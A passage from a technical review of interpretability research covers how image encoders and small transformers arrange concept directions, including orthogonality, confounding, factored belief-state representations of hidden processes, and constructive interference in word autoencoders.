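The second step alone would allow overlapping write directions. For example, the read-out (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the hunting direction (0.6, 0.8), although flying and hunting overlap. The third step rules this out by making each concept's write and read-out directions parallel, and it depends on how gradient descent picks a boundary. Standard training therefore requires orthogonality, but other ways of building a read-out can work without it. An earlier paper, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), proves that this is possible for two concepts with many values each. If the vectors are exactly additive and the parts are linearly independent, two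 combinations per value are enough to construct a classifier that labels all the others correctly, even if the parts are not perpendicular.

The proof also supports using the ordinary inner product in this setting. Changing coordinates alters which line between two groups is shortest, so gradient descent on fixed vectors depends on ordinary lengths and angles, even though other inner products can describe the same classifications.

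The converse of the theorem also holds. If the vectors are additive and the changes are perpendicular, any permitted training set gives the correct read-outs. The combinations form 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in concept i, so a set with more than half of all combinations must contain at least one complete pair. The difference between that pair's two vectors is the direction required to read out concept i.

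### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues tested more than two dozen pretrained encoders on three main image collections: simple coloured shapes, computer-generated animals in various settings, and photographs of real objects. Each collection covers every combination of its attributes. The shapes come in 180,000 combinations of colour, shape, size, orientation and position. One can estimate the part of the vector that belongs to "red" by averaging the vectors of all red images. Other attributes don't distort this average because they occur equally often with every colour.

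Sums of these parts explained between 0.4 and 0.6 of the variance in the trained encoders' vectors, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained encoder. Before measuring this, Uselis and colleagues restricted the vectors to the directions that linear probes use and whitened them so that a few high-variance directions couldn't dominate the result. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because, in one of their two-dimensional illustrations, a representation with no information about one of its two concepts scores 0.56 after whitening. The gap between trained and untrained encoders is more informative.

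The theorem predicts a cosine of zero between parts that belong to different concepts, such as a colour and a shape, when each part is measured from its concept's average. The mean absolute cosine was 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained encoders and 0.32 in the untrained one. Random vectors in 768 dimensions, a common width for these models, would average about 0.03. Training therefore seems to bring the parts much closer to perpendicular, but some overlap remains.

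Within a concept, for example between two colours, the figure was 0.53 to 0.55. The contrast with 0.09 to 0.12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem puts no condition on values of the same concept. If a concept has only two values, their parts point in exactly opposite directions from the average, so their absolute cosine is 1. Sizes and positions also tend to lie roughly along a line. The contrast almost disappeared in a further test with 80 nouns and 80 adjectives. One CLIP model had mean absolute cosines of 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives, while an untrained encoder had 0.49 within and across the two groups.

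Uselis and colleagues also tested generalization by training probes on 10% of the combinations and testing them on unseen ones. Encoders whose vectors were closer to additive had higher accuracy on all three collections, and the trend held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%. They describe this as a positive correlation but give no coefficient in the text. Because they compared existing models, the correlation could arise because better encoders are both more additive and more accurate.

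The 2025 study comes closer to a causal test because Uselis and colleagues controlled the training data. They trained ordinary image networks from scratch on pairs of attributes. Training on four times as many images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations. Training on more combinations did help. With at least three quarters of the combinations in training, the additive form explained over 80% of the variance, the average cosine across concepts was below 0.2, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets. With between a quarter and three quarters of them in training, a probe trained on all combinations could read the attributes perfectly, but the network's own accuracy on unseen ones was only 60 to 80%. Varied data improved both the geometry and the accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether better geometry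 alone would improve accuracy.

### Confounding and overlap

Ordinary photographs don't cover every combination of attributes equally. Many red things are also round, for instance, so a difference of means for "red" includes some roundness. *ConceptBasis* treats this confounding separately from geometric overlap because each can occur without the other.

Confounding is an error in the estimated direction, so correcting it doesn't require changing the model. In the earlier example, the true directions were (1, 0) and (0, 1), but correlated data gave differences of means of (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Subtracting 0.6 times the second estimate from the first holds the second concept fixed and gives (0.64, 0), which is the true direction (1, 0) scaled by 0.64.

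Geometric overlap is a property of the model's vectors. If the true directions had a cosine of 0.3, the same correction would recover them with a cosine of 0.3. Balanced data would remove the confounding but not this overlap.

For many concepts, the correction is a joint regression. Let each row of Z be an image's vector and each row of Y its concept labels, with the averages subtracted from both. For n images, the estimated directions are the rows of

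B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n,

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number that steadies the estimate when concepts are rare or strongly correlated. The inverse matrix removes the effect of correlations between the labels. In the example with u and v, the inverse of G corrected for inner products between the directions, which is a different problem.

*ConceptBasis* also changes the vectors themselves. It keeps a SigLIP 2 encoder fixed and adds adapters, small networks that turn the encoder's image and caption vectors into new vectors with 256 entries. Training matches images with their captions and penalizes overlap between the jointly estimated directions of 256 concepts, such as "edible" and "electronic". A multimodal language model chose the concepts and labelled every image for each one.

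The main test uses 278 kinds of object that were not in the adapters' training data, with one image of each. It takes ten attributes of one image, adds up each image's readings for those attributes, and checks whether the original image is among the five with the highest totals. Shared components lower accuracy in this test because the sum counts them several times.

| Adapter training | Direction estimate | Overlap | Right image in top five |
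|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | group means | .171 | .572 |
| Captions only | joint regression | .111 | .575 |
| Captions only | joint regression, made perpendicular afterwards | 0 | .657 |
| Captions and separation of group means | group means | .124 | .620 |
| Captions and separation of group means | joint regression | .109 | .518 |
| *ConceptBasis* | joint regression | .057 | .728 |
| Captions and direct training on retrieval | joint regression | .104 | .822 |

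Compared with separating the group-mean directions, *ConceptBasis* reduced the overlap (the root-mean-square cosine) from .124 to .057, slightly below the .0625 expected for random directions in 256 dimensions. It also raised retrieval from .620 to .728, while ordinary matching of images with captions was practically unchanged.

The first two rows show the two faults separately. Changing only the estimate lowered the overlap from .171 to .111, so more than a third of the original overlap came from confounding. Retrieval hardly changed because the adapter's vectors were the same. Separating the group means during training pushed the wrong vectors apart, and retrieval with the jointly estimated directions fell to .518.

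Low overlap only partly explains good retrieval. Three adapters in the table have almost the same overlap under joint regression, between .104 and .111, but their retrieval scores are .518, .575 and .822. The best of them was trained on the retrieval task itself. Testing read-outs corrected with an inverse matrix could also show how much of the gain is possible without changing the vectors. The comparison in the table instead used the nearest set of perpendicular directions, which don't cancel the overlap between the original ones.

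Removing confounding makes concepts harder to detect. On a subset of the concepts, group means ranked an image with the concept above one without it 90.7% of the time, compared with 86.8% for *ConceptBasis*. Correlated properties can help detection, as when roundness suggests that something is edible. The regression controls only for concepts on its list, so an omitted concept can still distort the directions.

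### Which attribute belongs to which object

A sum of attributes cannot represent everything in a picture. "Red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" have the same sum whether the cube is red and the sphere blue or the other way round. The theorem doesn't cover this problem, because it treats each input as a single list of attributes.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied CLIP vectors for scenes with two objects. Parts for individual attributes explained 71% of the variance in the image vectors, and parts for whole objects explained 84%. After subtracting the attribute parts, they trained new linear probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.05 for attributes, but only from 0.96 to 0.85 for whole objects. The vectors therefore contain information about how attributes are paired that the sum of the attribute parts doesn't capture. An untrained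 encoder showed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling from 0.76 to 0.06 for attributes and from 0.71 to 0.66 for objects, so the pattern doesn't require training.

CLIP's pairings don't follow a simple rule that extends to new objects. When Uselis and colleagues trained a small network to predict CLIP's image vectors from lists of attributes, its predictions identified unseen objects less than 20% of the time. But transformers trained from scratch on artificial scenes learned to handle unseen objects after training on enough combinations. Sums plus products of attribute vectors approximated the transformers' representations best. Products can distinguish the pairings. If red is 1, blue is 2, cube is 3 and sphere is 5, a red cube and a blue sphere give 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, while a blue cube and a red sphere give 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11.

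### What carries over to language models

The proof doesn't depend on images, so it would also apply to vectors from a language model that met the same conditions, but probably none does. The theorem assumes at least as many dimensions as concepts, which rules out superposition. It also assumes that every combination of concepts exists and that the read-outs are retrained while the encoder stays fixed, whereas a language model learns all its layers together. Overlapping directions in a language model are therefore compatible with the theorem and may mean only that stability fails, as with the wolf at a cosine of 0.3. Small transformers trained on known processes can help answer the separate question of whether training on next-token prediction produces perpendicular subspaces.

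Confounding is also a problem in language models. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained concept directions for language models on data where the concept was strongly correlated with its context, then tested them with the correlation weakened or reversed. In one task, the concept was whether a subject is singular or plural, and the context was either a simple phrase or one with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". Their method splits each direction into a part shared by all contexts and a perpendicular part for each context. In these tests, it measured concepts more accurately than standard probes and differences of means did. The context-specific parts sometimes also made steering more effective. This suggests that a concept can have somewhat different directions in different contexts, whereas the theorem requires a change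 from singular to plural to be the same vector in every context.

Overlap between concept directions can also be associated with errors in language models. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested whether models can judge if a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether it is true. On valid arguments, Qwen2.5-32B was right 100% of the time when the conclusion was true and 61% when it was false. Across two Qwen models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, the directions for validity and plausibility had average cosines of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for validity and an unrelated classification task with the same vocabulary. Across ten models, those with more similar validity and plausibility directions tended to confuse the two concepts more.

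Some of this overlap may come from confounding. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the models' own answers, and the models more often called an argument valid when its conclusion was true. The "valid" group therefore contained a higher share of true conclusions, which would shift its average towards plausibility. But this confounding can't explain their steering result. They estimated the plausibility direction from single statements, which have no premises and so can't be valid or invalid, and adding that direction to the model's state still changed its judgements of validity.

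## Small transformers trained on several hidden processes

Nobody has a complete list of the independent parts of natural text, so it is hard to check whether a language model represents each part in its own subspace. With artificial data, researchers can choose the parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from five processes running side by side. They could calculate exactly what a perfect predictor would need to track and compare it with the models' vectors.

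### Tracking one process

Three of the five processes follow the same rules, known as Mess3. Each has three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at every step. It keeps its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches the resulting state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2.

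Predicting the next symbol requires estimating the hidden state from the symbols so far. If all three states are equally likely at first, their probabilities after the symbol 0 are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and after a second 0 they are about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. Researchers call these probabilities a belief state. It contains all the information in the past symbols that helps predict future ones. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, any two determine the third, and we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported that a transformer trained on Mess3 alone reproduces these points in its residual stream, including the fractal pattern they form.

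The other two processes, called Bloch Walks, emit one of four symbols. No process with finitely many hidden states can reproduce a Bloch Walk exactly, although a single quantum bit can. Two numbers are again enough to describe everything that past symbols reveal about future ones.

### Joint and factored representations

Suppose two coins lie under separate cups. You think the first shows heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6, and you treat them as independent. A joint representation lists the probability of every combination: 0.48 for two heads, 0.32 for heads then tails, 0.12 for tails then heads, and 0.08 for two tails. Because these must add up to 1, the list varies in only three dimensions. A factored representation contains only 0.8 and 0.6, which takes two dimensions, and all four joint probabilities can be recovered by multiplying the probabilities for each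 coin.

The difference in dimension between the joint and factored representations grows quickly with the number of processes. Two Mess3 processes have nine combinations of states, so the joint representation needs eight dimensions, while the factored one needs four. With all five processes, the joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10.

The saving has a drawback when beliefs about the parts become connected. Suppose you know nothing about either coin and then hear that both show heads. If a different person checks each coin, and each is right 75% of the time, the probability of two heads is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. If one person reports on both coins, but half the time names a random combination without looking, the probability of two heads is 0.625, and the other three combinations have a probability of 0.125 each.

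In both versions, each coin shows heads with probability 0.75, so the factored representations are identical. If you then learn that the first coin shows tails, the probability that the second shows heads stays at 0.75 in the first version but drops to 0.5 in the second, because the person must have been guessing. Only the joint representation contains the information needed to make this update.

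Shai and colleagues call processes conditionally independent if each token updates the beliefs about each process separately, as with the two people checking one coin each. In their notation, a token multiplies the joint belief vector by a matrix and then rescales it to add up to 1. If the matrix splits into one part per process, then, for two processes,

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂,

where η₁ and η₂ are the separate beliefs, T₁ and T₂ are the separate updates, and ⊗ forms all products of entries. Beliefs that start out as a product therefore remain one, and the factored form loses nothing.

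The processes may still influence each other. For example, the second could follow different rules whenever the first emits a 0. Someone who sees both symbols knows which rules applied and can still update their beliefs about the two processes separately.

### Five processes in 432 tokens

At each step, the five symbols together determine one token. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations has its own arbitrary token number. The main model was a GPT-2-style transformer with four layers and a width of 120, trained to predict the next token in sequences of eight. Nothing in its input indicated that a token such as 347 stood for five separate symbols.

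After training, a linear regression accurately recovered the belief states of all five processes from the residual stream. This doesn't show whether the model represented the beliefs separately or jointly, because a linear regression can also recover separate beliefs from a joint representation. In the example with two coins, adding the joint probabilities 0.48 and 0.32 gives 0.8, the probability for the first coin. The number of dimensions the representation occupies is better evidence of which kind the model learned.

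Shai and colleagues therefore counted the principal components (perpendicular axes chosen to capture as much variance as possible) needed to explain 95% of the variance in the model's vectors. The count should be 10 for the factored form and 135 for the joint form, which has 242 dimensions but uneven variance across them. It was about 100 in the untrained model, fell below 10 early in training, then rose and settled at 11.

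A model with a width of 120 is too narrow for the full joint representation, so this result alone can't show that the model would factor if the joint representation also fit. The wider models are better evidence, because even at a width of 480, almost twice what the joint form requires, the vectors stayed close to the factored prediction. Longer sequences of 33 and 101 tokens made no meaningful difference. When Shai and colleagues linked the processes in a chain, with the rules for later processes depending on the symbols of earlier ones, 10 components were enough.

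The small number of dimensions is less surprising given how a transformer computes probabilities. If the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logit can be a sum of five terms. A context vector that varies in only 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 dimensions can therefore give exactly the right probabilities for all 432 tokens. The joint form would use more dimensions without improving the probabilities. This explains why there are few dimensions but not why the subspaces are orthogonal, since subspaces at other angles could produce the same logits with suitable output vectors.

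The model also learned to factor the tokens. The 432 token vectors entering the first layer varied appreciably in only about 12 dimensions, the number needed to give each process's symbols their own arrangement, with three symbols forming a triangle and four forming a tetrahedron. Different pairs of principal components sorted the tokens by the symbols of different processes, a pattern that was absent before training. This makes sense because two tokens that differ only in the fifth symbol have the same implications for the first four processes. However, every token occurred in training, so the experiment doesn't test unseen combinations, which are the subject of the theorem on image encoders.

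### Varying one process at a time

To find the directions that belong to one process, Shai and colleagues generated sequences in which only that process's symbols changed while the other four processes repeated a fixed sequence. They subtracted the average vector for each fixed sequence, which removed the contribution of the other four processes. They then pooled the results from many such sequences and calculated the principal components, which are the write directions of the process.

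Before training, each process moved the vector through about as many dimensions as all five did together. After training, the dimensions for the separate processes added up to 14, while the combined data needed 12, so some directions were still shared. Shai and colleagues call the orthogonality approximate. The extra dimensions seem to come from the Bloch Walks, which spread over as many as four dimensions each instead of the predicted two.

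A perfect match between these two numbers requires only that the subspaces be linearly independent, although Shai and colleagues treat it as equivalent to orthogonality. For example, two lines that meet at 30 degrees have one dimension each and together span two. The 95% threshold further weakens the test. If data vary equally along two lines, the combined data count as two-dimensional whenever the cosine between the lines is below 0.9, so the test misses large overlaps.

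A separate measure of overlap gives better evidence. For two lines, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them. For two planes, it averages two squared cosines, one for the closest pair of directions and one for the pair perpendicular to those. It is 0 for perpendicular planes and 1 for identical ones. During training, the overlap dropped markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the first two components of each process. These contained most of the belief geometry, and the later components captured little variance.

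Random planes in 120 dimensions would overlap by only about 0.017. But the untrained model's planes overlapped substantially, so training separated them, and the size of the space alone can't explain the change. The measurement does not project anything out, so the result is near-orthogonality rather than partial orthogonality.

Shai and colleagues suggest that later layers use these subspaces, because the same division already appears in the starting vectors, but they didn't test this by intervening on the subspaces. One could do so by replacing the part of a vector that lies in one process's plane with the corresponding part from another sequence. If the model uses the planes separately, this should change its predictions for that process without affecting those for the other four.

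### Angles within a plane

Within the plane of a single process, perpendicular directions would be less useful. Belief states of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) lead to similar predictions and lie close together in the triangle, where their directions from the centre have a cosine of 0.99. Perpendicular vectors would not preserve this similarity. The directions from the centre to the triangle's three corners can't be perpendicular, because they are 120 degrees apart however wide the model is.

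Shai and colleagues say this invalidates an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that all concepts would be perpendicular if the model had enough dimensions. The triangle is a counterexample if each hidden state counts as a concept. But if each process is a single two-dimensional concept, the assumption survives, because the planes of different processes are nearly perpendicular. Even then, an autoencoder that assigns one direction to each feature would have to split the triangle into several overlapping features. Words that often occur together can have overlapping vectors for a related reason.

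### Adding noise

In the noise experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens with random ones, depending on the run. A token is informative about all five processes unless it is random, in which case it is informative about none, and nothing marks which tokens are random. Beliefs about the processes therefore become dependent on each other, and a factored representation, which tracks each process separately, loses information.

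At every noise level, the models' vectors first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to the noise-free pattern with 5% noise or less, but with 10% or more they gradually spread into additional dimensions as the models learned to use the connections. Even at 50% noise, the final distribution of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

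Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training tends to find factored solutions even when another solution would predict better. The order of learning fits this conclusion, but a simpler explanation is that gradient descent usually learns the most useful information first. The separate beliefs probably account for most of the achievable accuracy here, in which case a model with no bias towards factoring would also learn them before the connections between them. Data in which the connections matter more than the separate states would be a better test.

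The number of dimensions is also limited evidence of factoring, because ten dimensions need not form five perpendicular planes. The main models had a width of 120, which was too small to represent the full joint form at any noise level.

Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a running state, also tended to factor, but less sharply than transformers. A simple recurrent network of width 32 needed 10 components, like the transformers, but one of width 64 needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind, spread their variance more widely even at width 32. A linear read-out recovered all five processes from every network. Even a simple recurrent network of width 256, which had enough room for the joint form, was much closer to the factored prediction.

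### From five processes to natural text

Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that large models also use factored representations. A joint representation of 20 independent three-state processes would need about 3.5 billion dimensions, while a factored one would need 40. Natural text surely has more than 20 parts, so they argue that a large model can't represent all of them jointly.

This is a convincing argument against a full joint representation, but it gives no reason to expect perpendicular subspaces. The small transformers needed only about 10 of their 120 dimensions, so they had plenty of room to keep the subspaces perpendicular. A model of width 4,096 has room for at most 2,048 perpendicular planes. If it tracks more parts than that, some of the planes must overlap, as in superposition. A model could also represent a few closely connected parts jointly and keep the rest separate.

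Natural text also often violates conditional independence. For example, someone who writes "Great, another meeting" is either sincere and pleased or sarcastic and annoyed. A model that stored only the probability of sarcasm and the probability of annoyance would lose the connection between them. The noise experiment suggests that models eventually learn such connections if they matter enough.

Text also comes from many sources that take turns instead of running side by side. In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained a transformer on sequences that each came from one of two different Mess3 processes. The best predictor tracks both which process is active and its hidden state, so the belief about each process shrinks as evidence for the other accumulates. A linear read-out explained 98.5% of the variance in these beliefs, compared with about 45% in an untrained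 network. The beliefs varied in five dimensions, but the next-token probabilities varied in only two, so the model had learned more than those probabilities. The five-process data can't be used to test this, because each belief state there corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities. However, the geometry appeared most cleanly when the initial weights were small, and Ray and colleagues predict factored subspaces in richer mixtures but don't demonstrate them.

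In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) found less separation between processes in another small transformer, trained on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks with different settings, again combined into 432 tokens. The principal components that best showed one process also separated the symbols of at least one other, which Levinson interprets as processes sharing directions. But if two processes cause equal variance along perpendicular directions, principal components can mix them arbitrarily. Measuring the overlap between subspaces found by varying one process at a time would show whether the results really conflict.

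Levinson also searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes that might represent beliefs. In five of 13 candidate groups of autoencoder features, position in the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. This was true of none of the three random control groups. Steering also changed the generated text as expected in only one of the five groups, and that group's score of 0.419 was not far above the best control score of 0.358. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

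*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) reports the most realistic controlled test so far. Jerpelea steered Gemma-2-2B along one of eight nearly perpendicular directions while it wrote ordinary text, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from this text alone. A linear read-out explained 49% of the variance in the optimal beliefs about the active direction. It explained 41% for a control model whose training text switched at random among the eight directions, so most of the score required only recognizing the current direction, without knowledge of the ring.

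The eight states formed a ring in the trained model's vectors. Of all 2,520 possible orders, the true order fitted best, though the ring accounted for only 38% of the variance among the states' average vectors. Neighbouring states also tended to have more similar vectors, even though the original steering directions were nearly perpendicular. This supports the idea that overlap within a subspace reflects how the states follow one another. The experiment had only one hidden variable, so it couldn't test whether different variables get separate subspaces, and Jerpelea leaves that to future work.

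Some experiments on pretrained models involve two hidden structures or quantities. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces an experiment from *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) by giving Llama 3.2 1B sequences of random numbers drawn from a distribution with two parameters. Changing one parameter moved the model's vector along one curve, and changing the other moved it along a second curve.

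Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one on either a grid or a ring. When they mixed the two kinds of sequence equally, principal components of the model's vectors showed both structures, in what they describe as orthogonal subspaces. Principal components are always orthogonal, though, so this doesn't show that the model itself keeps the structures in orthogonal subspaces. Kowalyshyn and colleagues list measuring the alignment of the subspaces as a next step.

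They did test whether the model uses the information. Adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors to the model's state on ring sequences moved its predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The model's predictions therefore depend on which structure it has inferred. But this intervention exchanges one structure for the other, so it doesn't test whether one can be changed while the other stays the same, as separate subspaces should allow.

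## A word autoencoder in which overlap helps

In most of the cases so far, overlap between concept directions causes errors that a read-out has to correct. But overlap helps when two words usually appear in the same texts, because each word is evidence for the other and the overlap automatically adds that evidence to the reading. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on lists of words from Wikipedia and found many such helpful overlaps, which they call constructive interference.

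### Overlap as noise

The older account comes from toy networks built by Elhage and colleagues, which used artificial features that were mostly rare and independent of each other. These networks add a learned constant, called a bias, to each reading and then apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

When a single feature is active, the ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so negative overlap adds no error. The networks often stored two features in opposite directions along one dimension, as in the earlier example from Shi and colleagues. By their formulas, if each feature is independently present 5% of the time, this arrangement has an average squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for using the dimension for one feature and always reading the other as absent.

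Positive overlap also requires a negative bias. In the pentagon of five features, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31. If each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 for an active feature and 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 for its neighbours. The bias filters out the overlap, but this requires longer vectors.

Related concepts often cluster together in real language models, although on this account a network should keep its overlaps small or negative. The months of the year, for example, form a circle on which neighbouring months are close. Elhage and colleagues had already seen hints of this clustering with pairs of features that were always present or absent together. These features took perpendicular directions if there was room and lay side by side if there wasn't. When they were also common, they merged into a single direction.

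### The word lists

Prieto and colleagues wanted data with realistic correlations but known features. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, removed very common words such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Each example is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They used about 1.6 million blocks for training and 180,000 for validation.

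The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a shorter vector. Each word i has a direction wᵢ, and the vector for a block is the sum of the directions of its words. To read a word, the network takes the inner product of this vector with the word's direction, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 when it is absent, the reading is

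ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other words j. The first term is the signal, which comes from the word itself. The sum is the interference.

This network reads each word along the same direction it writes it, so it can't choose a separate read direction that avoids interference from overlapping words. Interference is noise if it is unrelated to whether the word is present. But if it is high when the word is present and low when the word is absent, it can supply part of the correct reading, and the word's own signal can be weaker.

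### Two words in one dimension

Suppose "Lennon" and "McCartney" always appear together, and the network gives both the weight 1/√2 in a single dimension. When they appear, the vector is 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2, and the reading for each word is √2 × 1/√2 = 1, half from the word itself and half from the other word. When neither appears, both readings are 0. All these readings are exact, even though the cosine between the two directions is 1. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas two perpendicular directions of length 1 would need two dimensions and their squared weights would add up to 2.

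When "Lennon" appears alone, the vector is 1/√2 and the read-out is 0.5 for both words. The correct values are 1 for "Lennon" and 0 for the other word, so the total squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the two words are equally likely to appear alone, no read-out can do better on average, because the vector is the same whichever word appeared.

Opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1, have the reverse problem. The network reads each word correctly when it appears alone, but when both appear, the vector is zero and the network reads both as absent, giving a squared error of 2. The shared direction is therefore more accurate on average if the words appear together more than a quarter as often as one appears without the other.

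### Why compression favours overlap

Weight decay is a common training penalty that keeps the sum of a network's squared weights small. In a network that filters out interference, each word must produce a reading of about 1 by itself. Every direction must then have a length of about 1, or more for the pentagon, so the squared weights add up to roughly d, the number of words.

Constructive interference can require much less total squared weight. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the word directions, so that WᵀW contains all their inner products. If the data vary in only m dimensions, WᵀW can be the projection onto those dimensions, which leaves every example unchanged and so makes all the readings exact. The total squared weight is the sum of the diagonal entries of WᵀW, which are the squared lengths of the word directions. For any projection, this sum equals the number of dimensions it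 projects onto, here m. In the example with "Lennon" and "McCartney", all four entries of WᵀW are 0.5, so the diagonal adds up to 1.

With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the total would fall from about 10,000 to 1,000. On average, only a tenth of a word's reading would come from the word itself, and the rest would come from the words around it.

Real word lists don't fit exactly into m dimensions, but a few shared patterns, such as topics, account for much of their variation. When m is small, it makes sense to use the dimensions for these patterns. The variation that doesn't fit causes errors, some of which the network can remove with the ReLU and a negative bias, so filtering and constructive interference can work together. This reasoning compares two idealized solutions and doesn't prove that training will find either. Prieto and colleagues say they can't fully explain when each mechanism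 dominates.

### Twelve artificial months

They first tested the idea on twelve artificial features arranged in a ring, like the months. Each example starts from a random point on the ring, and features near that point are more likely to be present. They trained autoencoders of different widths on these data, with and without a ReLU.

The linear network, which had no ReLU, learned the principal components of the data. Below six dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same ring as the linear one, with overlapping directions for neighbouring features. From six to ten dimensions, it instead put features that seldom occur together in opposite directions. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs. At twelve dimensions, every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

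The correlations in the data stayed the same, so only the available space can explain the change. A network with enough space may therefore represent closely related concepts with perpendicular directions.

### Words from Wikipedia

In the networks trained on Wikipedia, related words had similar directions. When a network had 200 dimensions, plots showed separate clusters for verbs, names, sports and other categories, with smaller clusters for medicine and astronomy within the sciences. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as the argument about squared weights predicts. This evidence is visual, although two other plotting methods also showed clusters.

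In the Wikipedia data, "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". A network with 1,000 dimensions reproduced this pattern by arranging the directions for the months in a circle. The directions for seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they tend to appear with, so "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". A block that names all twelve months hardly raises it, because their contributions almost cancel.

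A separately trained linear read-out explained 98% of the variance in which months were present. This shows that the overlap does little damage, but not that it helps, because a separate read-out can correct for it.

The readings for individual words are better evidence. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network only the word "Beatles", it could hardly reconstruct the word. In real blocks, the readings explained more than half of the variance for "Beatles" and for the surnames of the band's members. The reading for "Beatles" was better in 81% of the validation blocks that contained it than when the word was alone. The figure was also 81% for "Christmas", whose reading is only 0.2 by itself. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears with words such as "barometric", the context improved every reading. When the related words appear without the target word, the negative bias and the ReLU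 keep the reading near zero.

These comparisons show that the network relies on context, but they probably exaggerate its benefit. Blocks with a single word from the vocabulary must be extremely rare in training, so the network got little training in handling them.

Overlap didn't help every word equally. In a network with 800 dimensions, linear read-outs recovered the 522 most frequent words to the required accuracy, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear read-out. The remaining 5,405 presumably fell short of that accuracy with both. Even words with poor readings tended to lie in sensible clusters, so a direction can have the right neighbours and still give a poor reading of its own concept. Frequent words also get separate directions in narrower networks than rare words do. As the networks grew wider, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the first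 ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in an orderly pattern.

The clusters and circles also appeared with text from a different source, and in a small transformer. However, Prieto and colleagues trained that transformer to list all the words in its input so far, which is much more like the autoencoder's task than next-token prediction is.

### Where the circle comes from

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why the months also form a circle in ordinary word embeddings. Training such embeddings amounts to finding the strongest patterns in a table of how often words occur near each other. If the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, these patterns are waves around the year. The slowest are a sine and a cosine with one peak a year, and using them as coordinates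 places the months on a circle. The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings and in the internal states of large language models.

The circle doesn't depend on months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month-month entries from a table based on Wikipedia and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months, excluding "May" because it has other meanings, still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words carry information about the season, such as "ski", which appears more often with "December" than with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not.

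Two months can therefore overlap because both are related to a third concept, the time of year. Partial orthogonality describes this situation. One could project the plane of the circle out of the month vectors and measure the remaining overlap, although the faster waves might leave some.

Similar shapes can also arise when nothing in the data is correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which compass direction one American city lies from another, using each pair of cities only once. A linear read-out then explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%. This network therefore uses its map of the cities to compute the answer, whereas the circle in the word autoencoder can arise just from compressing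 correlated words.

### Counting only the overlaps that occur
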